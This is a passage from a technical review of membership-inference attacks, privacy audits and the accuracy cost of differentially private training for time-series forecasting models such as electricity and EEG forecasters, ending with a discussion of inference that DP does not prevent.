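Johansson and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements for forecasting. One of their two datasets consists of electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity, from patients at Temple University Hospital. They used 100 recordings, with 250 measurements a second from three electrodes at the front of the head, and kept 15,000 time steps of each, or one minute per patient. Each window contains 0.4 seconds of context and 0.08 seconds to predict.

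The electricity dataset covers 370 customers in Portugal between 2011 and 2014. The researchers selected 100 of them and used 15,000 hourly readings from each, or about 20 months of data. They excluded customers whose average consumption was below about 50 kilowatts. A typical home averages less than one kilowatt, so most of the 100 are probably businesses or large buildings, although the researchers call them households. The results may not carry over to ordinary homes, whose consumption is more irregular.

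In each run, the model was trained on data from 20 users (patients or electricity customers). Data from another 20 determined when training should stop, 20 users served as non-members, and the attacker had access to the data of the other 40. The researchers tested two forecasting models on each dataset, a two-layer LSTM and N-HiTS. N-HiTS is a feed-forward network that processes the whole input at once, whereas an LSTM keeps a running summary. It analyses the input at several time resolutions and was more accurate than the LSTM on both datasets.

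Both attacks are set up as games. In the record-level game, a coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a window from the training data or one from a user outside it. The attacker can query the model, knows how the developer trained it, and has to say where the window came from. In the user-level game, the attacker receives all 14,881 windows of one user, scores each one and multiplies the scores as if the windows were independent.

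Johansson and colleagues adapted the likelihood-ratio attack to forecasting. The attacker trains 64 reference models in the same way as the target to judge whether a forecast is suspiciously good. Their versions of the attack use measures such as the forecast error on a window and how closely the forecast matches the true readings in trend and seasonal pattern. A multi-signal version combines six of these measures. They also introduced the Deep Time Series (DTS) attack, in which a neural network learns to recognise members of the training set directly from pairs of true readings and forecasts.

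The strongest attacks are "online", meaning the attacker trains some of the reference models on data from the users whose membership in the training set is being tested. An "offline" attacker has only other people's data. The table shows the best result of any attack in each column, averaged over five runs.

| Data and model | Windows found, online (0.1% false positives) | Users found, online (no false positives) | Users found, offline (no false positives) |
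|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, N-HiTS | 23.3% | 100% | 42% |
| EEG, LSTM | 3.8% | 41% | 19% |
| Electricity, N-HiTS | 6.7% | 73% | 13% |
| Electricity, LSTM | 4.8% | 38% | 9% |

Users are far easier to detect than windows because weak evidence from thousands of windows adds up. Against N-HiTS on the EEG data, one version of the likelihood-ratio attack found 7.41% of windows at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but it identified 100% of users with no false positives in all five runs. Even a small fraction of a patient's windows was enough for strong results. Testing only single windows would therefore have badly underestimated the risk.

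Online attacks suit an auditor who wants to know the worst case, but an outside attacker may be unable to run them. The offline results on the electricity data, 9% and 13%, are only slightly better than chance, since with 20 members and 20 non-members, random scores would place 4.8% of members above every non-member. The perfect result on EEG data applies only to an attacker who already holds the exact minute of recording that the model trained on. Johansson and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could recognise a patient from a recording made on another day.

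They suggest that EEG models leaked more because brain signals differ more between people than electricity use does, the recordings have three channels instead of one, and the measurements are much more frequent. A large gap between training and test error did not reliably predict leakage. On EEG data, the error was about 80% higher on unseen patients than on training patients for both types of model, yet attackers found every user with one type and at most 41% with the other.

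In further tests with N-HiTS on the electricity data, Johansson and colleagues lengthened the forecast from 5 to 80 hours, and all the attacks they tried generally found a larger share of windows. The DTS attack also became better at finding users, while the likelihood-ratio attacks on users worked best at about 20 hours. Leakage fell at both the window and user level as the total number of users rose from 50 to 200, which corresponds to 10 to 40 users in the training data. An electricity company has far more customers than this, and attacks on a model trained on thousands of users might do considerably worse.

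### Forecasting models trained with DP-SGD

Johansson and colleagues then trained N-HiTS on the electricity data with DP-SGD, using batches of 1,024 windows and a clipping norm of 10. They varied the noise multiplier σ and ran two online attacks on single windows. The attack columns give the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the MAE is in rescaled units.

| Training | DTS attack | Multi-signal likelihood-ratio attack | MAE |
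|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 3.32% | 0.0886 |
| Clipping, no noise | 5.69% | 3.02% | 0.0918 |
| Clipping, σ = 0.2 | 5.71% | 2.85% | 0.0943 |
| Clipping, σ = 0.8 | 4.91% | 1.91% | 0.0980 |
| Clipping, σ = 1.0 | 3.26% | 1.88% | 0.1054 |

With the most noise, the stronger attack's success fell by more than half, while the MAE rose by 19%. Two error measures that do not depend on the scale of the data rose by 17% and 20%. Clipping alone accounted for more than a third of the fall in the DTS attack's success and raised the MAE by less than 4%, although it provides no DP guarantee without noise. This gives some support to the idea that clipping explained part of the result for text at very large ε. The most private model still leaked, since the attack's success rate of 3.26% was about 33 times the false positive rate.

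The size of the effect is uncertain. In the main experiments, the DTS attack's success rate against the same type of model on the same data had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points between runs. That is nearly as large as the fall from 7.12% to 3.26%, and the DP results include no measure of spread. Both attacks weakened as the noise increased, so the effect is probably real, but small differences between rows may be due to chance. The test also covers only one type of model and one dataset.

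Johansson and colleagues do not report an ε, but their settings allow a rough estimate of the guarantee, assuming that the 20 training users supplied 297,620 windows, training ran for the maximum of 50 passes, and the program drew its batches at random. With σ = 1, the Gaussian DP value μ for a single window is then about 0.54, which limits the true positive rate to about 0.5% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The DTS attack reached 3.26%, about six times that limit.

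The likely reason is that the attack benefits from the user's other, overlapping windows. This training offers practically no guarantee for a whole user. A batch of 1,024 windows from 20 users contains about 51 from each user. At each of some 14,500 steps, these can together move the sum of the gradients by up to 51C, compared with noise of C.

A user-level attack on the private models would therefore have been the most informative test, but Johansson and colleagues did not run one. Attacks on the ordinary version of this model found up to 73% of users. The table does not show whether DP-SGD lowered that figure, and the guarantee gives no reason to expect that it did.

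### Recurrent and feed-forward networks

The type of network may also affect how much a model leaks and how well DP protects it. *On the Privacy Risks of Deploying Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yang, Gohari and Topcu, 2023) compares feed-forward networks with recurrent ones, which include LSTMs. The tasks were image classification, French-to-English translation, and a game in which a program navigates four rooms. For each task, Yang and colleagues trained two networks of nearly equal size on the same data. Membership attacks were consistently more accurate against the recurrent networks.

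In the game, both networks earned about the same reward on new floor plans as on training ones. But the recurrent network needed about 20 steps to reach the goal on training plans and 35 on new ones, while the feed-forward network needed about 35 on both. The recurrent network had memorised the training plans, even though the reward barely depended on the number of steps. Yang and colleagues also trained networks on one batch of data after another. Attacks on the earliest batches soon became no better than guessing for feed-forward networks but still worked for recurrent ones.

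The recurrent networks were also harder to protect. Penalising large weights did little to reduce attacks on recurrent networks for images and translation, though it protected the feed-forward networks considerably. With the same noise multiplier, and so the same DP guarantee, DP-SGD reduced the performance of recurrent networks more than that of feed-forward networks in all three tasks.

In forecasting, by contrast, Johansson and colleagues found that N-HiTS leaked more than the LSTM. But they did not match the two models for size. Judging by the layers they describe, N-HiTS had well over ten times as many weights, and it was also more accurate. Yang and colleagues did not test forecasting, and they measured attacks by average accuracy, which can hide how well attacks work at low false positive rates. So there is no good evidence yet that choosing one type of network over the other makes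 a forecasting model safer.

### What audits can and cannot establish

An attack may fail because the model leaks little or because the attack is weak. In Johansson and colleagues' results, an older method that combines many small classifiers found almost none of the windows in the EEG data and at most 15% of the users whose data trained N-HiTS. Other attacks identified every user, so a developer who had tried only the older method might have wrongly called the model safe.

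A successful attack is stronger evidence, because it shows that the model leaks at least a certain amount. Privacy audits express this amount as a lower bound on ε or μ, which can be compared with the upper bound from the proof. The auditor plants some canaries in the training data, keeps others out, and counts how many of each the attack flags. *SnapAudit* (2025) computes the bound as

$$\mu_{\text{lower}}=\Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR}_{\text{low}})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}_{\text{high}})$$

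Here TPR_low and FPR_high are the lowest true positive rate and the highest false positive rate consistent with the counts at the chosen confidence level, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies.

Suppose an auditor plants 1,000 canaries in the training data and holds out another 1,000, and the attack flags 30 of the planted canaries and one of those held out. With 95% confidence for each rate, the true positive rate is at least 2.2% and the false positive rate is at most 0.47%. This gives a μ of at least 0.57, equivalent to an ε of about 2.3 at δ = 0.00001. If the developer had claimed a μ of 0.3, the training program or the accounting would almost certainly contain an error. If the developer had claimed a μ of 1, the audit would be consistent with the claim but would not confirm it. If the attack had flagged no canaries, the lower bound would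 be zero, which is consistent with any claim.

The choice of canaries largely determines how much leakage an audit detects. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that specially designed images gave lower bounds on ε several times higher than those in earlier work. The improvement was less consistent at ε = 1, where the noise hides most of the signal. An audit with poorly chosen canaries can therefore make a model look several times more private than it is.

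For text, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the canaries. The model runs at a raised temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, so the messages are unusual but still resemble real ones. Completely random text can be too strange for a lightly fine-tuned model to learn, in which case the audit misses leakage that affects real users. The generated canaries contain no private data, so an auditor can read them freely and insert several copies of each to test how well the model protects repeated secrets. The main results are for non-private models, but the method also works with DP-SGD.

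Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting the canaries in the training run that produces the final model. This avoids a second run and addresses the problem that Hu and colleagues found, since the audit then applies to the model people will use. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes Google's open-source library for private training, which can compute audit measures at each step.

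An audit of a forecasting model also needs canaries that match the privacy unit. To test a guarantee for whole users, the auditor would have to plant many complete artificial series, each with all its windows. In one of Johansson and colleagues' EEG runs, an attack perfectly separated 20 members from 20 non-members, but even that result establishes only that μ is at least about 2.2. With such small groups, an auditor could not distinguish a model with a moderate guarantee from one with none.

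## What private training costs in forecast accuracy

When Johansson and colleagues trained a forecasting model with DP-SGD, its average error rose by as much as 19%, although the training protected only single windows. Other forecasting studies report error increases from under 1% to well over 100%, and in one case private training improved the forecasts. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the studies protect and how they measure accuracy.

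### Where the loss comes from

Clipping makes the average update systematically wrong, and more data does not correct this. Suppose a model has to forecast consumption at 3 a.m. with a single number for 100 households. Ninety of them use 0.2 kilowatt-hours, and ten, which charge a car at night, use 2.2. Ordinary training on squared error settles on the mean, 0.4. Now take each household's gradient as the forecast m minus its reading, and set the clipping norm to 0.2. Training then settles where the two groups balance:

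$$90\,(m-0.2)=10\times 0.2$$

This gives a forecast of about 0.22 kilowatt-hours per household. For all 100 households, the model predicts a total of about 22 kilowatt-hours, but they actually use 40. The forecast per household would be the same for a million households in the same proportions.

The noise causes a different kind of error, which is random and grows with the size of the model. Each weight receives its own noise, so the noise on d weights has a total length of about σC√d. The clipped gradients of a batch of B records add up to a length of at most BC. With σ = 4 and B = 100, that maximum is 100C, while the noise has a length of about 40C in a model with 100 weights and 400C in a model with 10,000. Still, a large model does not always lose more accuracy than a small one, because much of the noise cancels out over thousands of steps and noise in weights that barely affect the forecast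 does little harm.

After averaging, the noise on each weight is proportional to σ/B, the noise-batch ratio. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) notes that this noise typically outweighs the randomness from training on small batches.

If the privacy unit is a household, B is the number of households rather than windows, so a company with 100 customers can average over at most 100 clipped gradients per step, however many years of readings it has.

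### Peaks and unusual households

Clipping and noise most affect records that the model predicts badly and that few others resemble, such as the one with the 3 a.m. spike in the earlier example. In forecasting, these are often windows with peaks and the records of unusual households.

Experiments on classification support this reasoning. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) reviews studies in which DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for underrepresented groups, even with loose privacy guarantees or only slightly unbalanced data. One found the same effect for squared error on an audio dataset, which is closer to forecasting. Researchers disagree about the main cause. The earliest study attributed the effect to the large gradients of small groups, which clipping shortens most, and a later one to changes in the direction of the average gradient. These explanations are compatible because shortening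 the minority's gradients more turns the average towards the majority's direction, as *SoftAdaClip* (2025) describes. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives limits on the test loss of small networks, which also depends on how much data each group has and how strong its distinguishing features are.

The same review cites a 2023 study that found groups need not differ in accuracy once developers tune the training settings specifically for DP. Several papers propose changing the clipping instead, with a separate norm for each group, a smooth limit in place of a hard one, or a norm that adapts during training. However, *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) shows that adaptive norms can shrink almost to zero, which severely harms accuracy for minorities, and proposes a lower bound to prevent this.

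There is less evidence for sequence data. *FedMamba-IoMT* describes a model that detects attacks on networks of medical devices. Private training at ε = 3 lowered the model's accuracy by 0.95% to 1.74% on three datasets. A score that gives every type of attack equal weight fell more sharply as ε decreased, because the model recognised rare attacks less reliably.

Arcolezi, Couchot and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Multivariate Time Series Forecasting of Aggregated Human Mobility*, forecast the number of mobile phone users in six areas of Paris half an hour ahead. In one set of experiments, they added noise to the counts before training. They measured accuracy with the root mean square error (RMSE), which gives large errors more weight by squaring errors before averaging them. For the smallest and largest areas, the table compares the RMSE with and without noise in the training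 data, using figures calculated from their results.

| ε per half-hour | RMSE, smallest area (4,166 people on average) | RMSE, largest area (116,777 people on average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | +1.0% | +1.6% |
| 0.040 | +3.5% | +1.2% |
| 0.036 | +7.1% | +1.1% |
| 0.032 | +11.4% | +0.1% |

The amount of noise is the same for small and large areas. At the strictest setting, its standard deviation is about 180 people if each person appears in only one count. This is more than 4% of the smallest area's average but less than 0.2% of the largest area's. Small differences between rows mean little because each row reports the best of ten runs, but the trend for the smallest area is clear.

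The result covers areas with thousands of people, so it is only indirect evidence about unusual households. Published work does not seem to measure how private training changes forecasts for individual households, or at peaks compared with other hours. An average error can hide a loss of accuracy confined to a few households or hours. If errors doubled for 5% of households and stayed the same for the rest, the average would rise by only about 5%.

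### Scoring a forecast that gives probabilities

Schuchardt and colleagues provide the most detailed accuracy results. Their models output a probability distribution for each future reading, so the researchers score them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead of the mean absolute error. For a forecast with cumulative distribution F, where F(x) is the predicted probability that the reading is at most x, and a true reading y,

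$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf 1[x\ge y]\bigr)^2\,dx$$

where the term 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. If the forecast is a single number, the score equals the absolute error.

Suppose a household uses 1.1 kilowatt-hours if it runs the washing machine and 0.3 otherwise, with equal probability. A forecast that gives each value a 50% chance has a CRPS of 0.2 whichever happens, while a forecast of exactly 0.7 has a CRPS of 0.4, which is worse. Unlike the mean absolute error, the CRPS therefore rewards a model for expressing uncertainty correctly.

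Schuchardt and colleagues approximate the score using nine points of the distribution and scale it by the size of the readings. For a single-number forecast, a score of 0.124 would mean an average error of 12.4% of the average reading.

### The cost of protecting one time step

The researchers used three standard datasets: hourly measurements from 862 traffic sensors over two years, hourly consumption of 321 electricity customers over three years, and output from 137 solar plants every ten minutes for a year. They trained four types of model on each, with five random seeds and δ = 10⁻⁷. Two of the models are DeepAR, a recurrent network, and iTransformer, a transformer, which is the type of network behind most language models. The other two are a simple feed-forward network and DLinear, a refined version of it designed to compete with transformers. The table shows the average CRPS on the traffic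 data, with the increase over ordinary training in brackets.

| Model | Without DP | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.124 | 0.142 (+15%) | 0.145 (+17%) | 0.157 (+27%) |
| Simple feed-forward | 0.136 | 0.193 (+42%) | 0.195 (+43%) | 0.207 (+52%) |
| iTransformer | 0.135 | 0.188 (+39%) | 0.193 (+43%) | 0.211 (+56%) |
| DLinear | 0.140 | 0.188 (+34%) | 0.192 (+37%) | 0.204 (+46%) |

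All the private models beat the seasonal baseline, which repeats the reading from 24 hours earlier and scored 0.251. Exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past readings, did worse on these data, at 0.407.

The two simple methods need no private training, because they use only a series' own past and a forecast for one customer reveals nothing about the others. If a private model can't beat them, there is little reason to train it. The next table shows the best score in each category.

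| Dataset | Best model without DP | Best at ε = 2 | Best at ε = 0.5 | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.124 | 0.142 | 0.157 | 0.251 |
| Electricity | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Solar | 0.654 | 0.792 | 0.820 | 1.120 |

On the electricity data, private training at ε = 0.5 worsens the best score by about 10%, which eliminates the best ordinary model's slight advantage over exponential smoothing. On the traffic data, the best score worsens by 27%, but the private model keeps about three quarters of the ordinary model's advantage over the seasonal baseline.

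No single architecture performed best under DP. DeepAR had the best private scores on traffic and solar data, and DLinear had the best on electricity data. On solar data at ε = 0.5, DLinear's score worsened from 0.860 to 1.287, making it less accurate than a forecast that repeats the previous day's values. Developers therefore need to compare models under private training, because the ranking without DP can be misleading.

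Raising ε from 2 to 8 barely helped. DeepAR's traffic score improved only from 0.142 to 0.141, still 14% worse than without DP. This is probably because the researchers fixed the noise multiplier for each dataset, at 4 for traffic, and trained until the model had used up its ε or reached a maximum number of passes. A larger ε therefore allowed more steps, each as noisy as before. A developer who accepts an ε of 8 could use less noise from the start, so these results probably overstate the loss of accuracy at large ε. The researchers chose the clipping norm by training without noise and lowering the norm until the validation loss rose, which suggests that noise causes more of the remaining drop in accuracy than clipping does.

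### The cost of protecting more than one time step

All the scores so far come from models with a privacy guarantee that covers a single reading, such as one hour of one customer's consumption. Schuchardt and colleagues also trained models at ε = 4 that protect up to w readings anywhere in a series. Accuracy hardly changed up to w = 4. Between w = 1 and w = 8, DeepAR's score on the traffic data rose from 0.142 to 0.166, and DLinear's score on the electricity data rose from 0.061 to 0.066, which is worse than exponential smoothing.

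The guarantee for any eight hours out of three years also covers much longer continuous stretches. DLinear's windows on the electricity data are 48 hours long, so eight scattered readings can affect 384 windows, the same number as a stretch of 337 consecutive hours. The model with a score of 0.066 therefore also protects any two consecutive weeks of a customer's consumption, such as a holiday, at ε = 4.

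Protecting a customer's whole history would require much more noise or many more customers. Each training step on the electricity data uses 128 of the 321 customers, with a noise multiplier of 2. The formula for structured subsampling gives an ε of about 4.3 for a whole customer after just one step. Schuchardt and colleagues do not measure how accurate the forecasts would be with this stronger protection.

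Adding noise to the targets allows more training steps for the same ε. At ε = 0.5 on the electricity data, this improved DLinear's score from 0.064 to 0.061 and the simple feed-forward network's from 0.072 to 0.067. Gains on the other datasets were smaller, and for DeepAR they were mostly within the variation between runs. These results assume that a protected person can change an electricity reading by at most 0.1, which is unrealistic for a customer with a separate meter.

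### What other studies found

Adding noise to the input data raised the average RMSE of Arcolezi and colleagues' model by 0.6% to 2.8%. This small loss is plausible because the counts are large and one person changes each by at most one. However, the ε of 0.032 to 0.065 covers only one half-hour. For someone present in all 3,120 half-hours of the training data, ε adds up to between 99 and 203.

Their results for DP-SGD look even better, with an RMSE at most 1.4% above the ordinary model's, but they are hard to explain. In the most private run, the noise multiplier was 500 and each batch contained five examples. The noise on every weight was therefore 100 times the maximum combined length of the five clipped gradients. Judging by its description, the network had over a million weights. A model should barely learn under these conditions. The error also hardly changed as the multiplier rose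 from 35 to 500. One possible explanation is that the software did not add the noise as intended.

In *Evaluating Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in Critical Infrastructures* (2021), Mercier, Lucieri and colleagues tested DP-SGD on 16 datasets in which a model assigns each series to a class, such as a type of heartbeat or electrical device. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 87.8 to 75.8, or from 87.5 to 79.7 without the two datasets on which the private model failed to train. The losses varied widely, from none on a dataset of road-surface measurements to a drop from 75.2 to 48.7 on one for identifying crops.

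Mercier and colleagues give no ε for this comparison. In a separate test on three datasets, performance on two dropped sharply once the noise multiplier exceeded about 0.2. At that level, one record's clipped gradient can be five times the noise's standard deviation, so the noise gave little protection even though it reduced performance.

Several studies use federated learning, in which each participant trains on its own data and sends only model updates to a server. A common choice is to clip the whole update and add noise to it, which makes the participant the privacy unit. *Differentially private federated learning for localized control of infectious disease dynamics* (Kerkouche, Zunker and colleagues, 2025) does this with COVID-19 cases from Germany's 400 counties. Its network predicts a county's cases a week ahead from the previous ten days.

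Private training at ε = 2 lowered R², the share of the variation that the model explains, from 0.95 to 0.94 for November 2020 and from 0.93 to 0.88 for March 2022. The unexplained share for March 2022 rose from 7% to 12%, so the typical error grew by about 30%. The forecasts were unusable below ε = 0.5. The absolute accuracy is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the test windows at random and many overlap with training windows from the same county.

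Kerkouche and colleagues also created artificial data for 10,786 smaller communities but decided not to report the accuracy scores. Most of these communities had few or no cases on many days, and adding more noise did not worsen the scores. The researchers took this as a warning sign that the scores greatly overstated the forecasts' accuracy. Household data with many readings near zero could cause similar problems.

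For household electricity, *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (2022) reports a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 9.7% without DP. With DP, under the same privacy budget, the error was 26.4% with a standard way of combining updates and 10.5% with the paper's own method. The training method can therefore matter as much as the budget. In *Federated Learning for Financial Forecasting* (2025), Noseda, De Luca and colleagues trained a model of stock-market volatility with deliberately strong, untuned noise, and the model stopped learning. They did not calculate an ε, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy would be lost under a reasonable privacy guarantee.

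### When DP seems to improve the forecast

In *FedChronos*, Sharma, Auluck and Azim (2026) privately fine-tune Chronos, a time-series foundation model that has already learned general patterns from many kinds of series. They know of no earlier work that adapts such a model through small federated updates. They use the smallest version, with 8.4 million weights, and adapt it to potato and onion prices at 15 Indian markets. Each market trains the model on its own prices, then clips its update and adds noise before sending it to the server.

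| Model | MAE (rupees per 100 kg) | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos without fine-tuning | 1,413 | 1,445 | 101.8% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 1,892 | 1,942 | 134.7% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 per round | 1,180 | 1,254 | 90.4% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 5 per round | 989 | 1,347 | 69.8% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 3 per round | 1,530 | 1,914 | 88.6% |

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the noise prevents overfitting, so privacy and accuracy can go together, but they compared their private models with a badly overfitted one. Without DP, validation error was lowest after five to seven rounds of training, but they continued for 50. Stopping early might have helped as much as adding noise, and they list this as a test for future work. Each result also comes from a single run. The baseline was very weak too, since forecasting zero for every price would give a MAPE of exactly 100%.

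Each ε in the table covers only one round, so the guarantee over all rounds is much looser. If the server sees every market's update, 50 rounds at ε = 5 give a total ε of about 57.

The two error measures also moved in opposite directions when ε went from 8 to 5, with the MAE falling by 16% and the RMSE rising by 7%. Sharma and colleagues think that the typical error fell while a few large misses remained on high-price series. But they average each measure over all the series, so the difference more likely reflects errors within a series that are much larger on some days than on others. This would fit the idea that private training does worst at unusual moments, but they do not report errors by day.

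### Which results are comparable

The table lists the main forecasting results together with what each guarantee covers.

| Study and task | Protected unit | ε | Change with private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuchardt and colleagues, traffic (DeepAR) | One hour at one sensor | 0.5 to 2 | CRPS +15% to +27% |
| Schuchardt and colleagues, electricity (DLinear) | One hour of one customer | 0.5 to 2 | CRPS +3% to +8% |
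| Schuchardt and colleagues, solar (DeepAR) | Ten minutes at one plant | 0.5 to 2 | CRPS +21% to +25% |
| Johansson and colleagues, electricity | One window | not reported | MAE up to +19% |
| Arcolezi and colleagues, phone users (noise in the data) | One person in one half-hour | 0.03 to 0.07 | RMSE +0.6% to +2.8% |
| Kerkouche and colleagues, COVID-19 cases | One county | 2 | R² from 0.95 to 0.94 and from 0.93 to 0.88 |
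| Sharma and colleagues, food prices | One market | 5 per round | MAPE from 134.7% to 69.8% |

Only the first three rows are directly comparable, because they share a method, a δ and a type of privacy unit. Even in those rows, an hour of traffic at a sensor and an hour of a customer's consumption differ greatly in sensitivity. Kerkouche and colleagues' result is the only one whose guarantee covers all of a participant's data throughout training. No row shows how much accuracy is lost when a household's complete history is protected in this way.

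### More users and larger batches

Adding users is the most reliable way to reduce the loss of forecast accuracy. Suppose a company has data from 10,000 households and trains for 10,000 steps, drawing 100 households per step. Each household drawn contributes one clipped gradient, and the company wants a Gaussian DP value μ of 1 for each household. The approximation used earlier for structured subsampling, adapted to adding or removing one household, gives the following noise levels.

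| Households | Batch size | Noise multiplier σ | Noise-batch ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.2 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.0012 |

Making batches ten times as large lowers the noise only slightly if the number of households stays the same, because each household takes part ten times as often and so needs more protection. If the number of households also grows tenfold, the noise falls by 90% at the same level of privacy. Larger batches alone help more when the noise multiplier starts below 1, as it did in the training of VaultGemma.

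*Private Federated Learning for High-dimensional Time Series* (2026) reports simulations in which adding participants reduced the error in the part of the model they shared. Under strict privacy, however, the joint model sometimes did no better than a model that one participant trained alone. The same problem arose with exponential smoothing on the electricity data.

Larger batches also take more computing time. According to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025), one pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long with DP-SGD as with ordinary training. Better software and smaller models can reduce the extra time considerably. For FedMamba-IoMT, private training took only 16% to 32% longer.

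### Public data and smaller updates

A model that has already learned general patterns from public data has less to learn from private data. Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 at ε = 6.8 to turn structured data into sentences. The smallest scored 38.5 and the largest 43.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts, compared with 48.1 without DP. Larger pretrained models kept more of their accuracy, even though DP-SGD adds noise to more weights. One likely reason is that they need only small changes to do the new task well.

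*Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) describes the same approach for the SwiftKey keyboard. The developers trained a model on general text, then fine-tuned it on users' typing with batches of 64,000 sentences. The model still lost some accuracy even at ε = 14, which is a weak privacy guarantee.

Developers can also train only a small part of the model. In *Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) train about 0.1% of the weights. They match the accuracy of the best private methods of the time and train 2 to 30 times as fast as full private fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues train about 98,000 added weights and leave the rest of Chronos unchanged. For the same σ and C, the noise vector is about one-ninth as long as it would be if they trained all 8.4 million weights.

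The public data remain outside the guarantee, and "public" can mean only that a developer has decided not to protect them. For example, *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) treats the first 14 months of London smart-meter readings from 3,000 randomly chosen households as public and uses them to train a model. The privacy guarantee covers only the other households. This split is convenient in an experiment, but an electricity company that did the same would leave 3,000 customers unprotected. A company using a time-series foundation model should also check whether the model's training data already included its own customers or people like them.

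### Synthetic data

A company can also train a generator privately to produce synthetic series. *Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data* (2026) argues that language models can do this while keeping realistic changes over time. The main benefit is that, once the generator has a privacy guarantee, developers can train any number of forecasting models on its output and compare as many settings as they like without further privacy loss. But DP affects the generator in the same way as a forecasting model. If clipping and noise have removed rare peaks from its output, no model trained only on the synthetic series can learn to forecast them.

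## Why a person's attributes may still be inferred

A useful forecasting model trained with differential privacy (DP) still learns patterns common to many households. Someone who knows a little about one household can apply those patterns to it, and may work out that its members do shift work or own an electric car. DP training does not prevent this, and it gives only weak protection to attributes that have few possible values, attributes that appear in many records, and data that people enter into the finished model. These four gaps have different causes, so fixing one does little to fix the others.

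### Patterns that apply to everyone

The usual example is a study that finds that smoking causes cancer. Suppose an insurer knows that a customer smokes but is unsure whether smoking causes lung cancer. In this invented example, the customer's risk of lung cancer is 16% if smoking causes it and 2% if not. The insurer thinks both equally likely, so it estimates the risk at 9%. After the study, the insurer raises its estimate to 16% and increases the premium. This can happen even if the customer took no part in the study. Using DP in the study would guarantee only that its result was almost equally probable with or without this customer's data.

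In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a much stronger standard, that access to a statistical database should not enable anyone to learn about a person what they could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, prove that no useful database can meet this standard in general. They imagine an attacker who knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This fact alone reveals little about Gross's height, but combined with a published table of average heights it gives the exact figure, even if Gross is not in the data.

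The proof turns this into a general recipe. Suppose the published statistics reliably answer some yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody could have guessed. A helper who knows the data converts those answers into a string of random-looking bits r, as long as the secret y, and publishes

$$z=y\oplus r$$

where the symbol ⊕ means flipping each bit of y wherever r has a 1. Without the statistics, r is unpredictable and z is close to pure noise. With them, anyone can recompute r and undo the flips. In a one-bit version, the helper might announce that a certain family is away if and only if the city's average consumption is above some threshold. If the average is equally likely to fall on either side, the announcement alone reveals nothing about the family, but the published average turns it into a fact. Adding noise to the statistics doesn't stop the attack as long as most of the answers stay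 right, because the helper can use an error-correcting code to make slightly different answers produce the same r.

Dwork and Naor concede that this attacker is arguably contrived. People who know a secret seldom publish it in scrambled form. The theorem therefore rules out a promise that no release will help anyone learn anything about a person, but it does not show how often real releases do harm. The insurer in the smoking example needed no helper, only a fact about the customer and one about the population.

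### Is this a breach of privacy?

Researchers have argued since at least 2011 about whether a privacy definition should prevent such inferences. Kifer and Machanavajjhala, whose *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* set out the problem of correlated records, hold that it should hide the evidence that someone took part. In their example, Bob introduces Alice to Charlie on a social network. Deleting Bob's account and all his links leaves the new link between Alice and Charlie, which is evidence about Bob. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of DP, replied in blog posts in 2016 that DP protects secrets that come from a person and was never meant to protect every secret about a person. McSherry argued that blocking all such inferences would stop people from learning from data at all, and doubted whether the word "privacy" should cover that kind of protection.

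Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "changing a record". In their example, Ada and her son Byron both take part in a private survey about a genetic disease. We could imagine someone overwriting Ada's survey record and leaving everything else alone. DP limits the effect of that change with the stated ε, whatever the relation between Ada and Byron. In the notation of causal statistics,

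$$\Pr(O=o\mid \mathrm{do}(D_i=d))\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(O=o\mid \mathrm{do}(D_i=d'))$$

where O is the published result, D_i is person i's record, and "do" means setting that record by hand. Tschantz and colleagues prove that DP is equivalent to this inequality holding for every person and every possible population.

We could instead compare populations in which Ada's record happens to show the disease with populations in which it does not. Byron's record will then tend to differ too, so the published result can differ by more than e^ε allows. The inequality holds for this comparison only if people's records are independent, which is why some papers say that DP "assumes" independence. Changing Ada's genes, rather than just her record, would also affect the result through both records, with a combined limit of 2ε.

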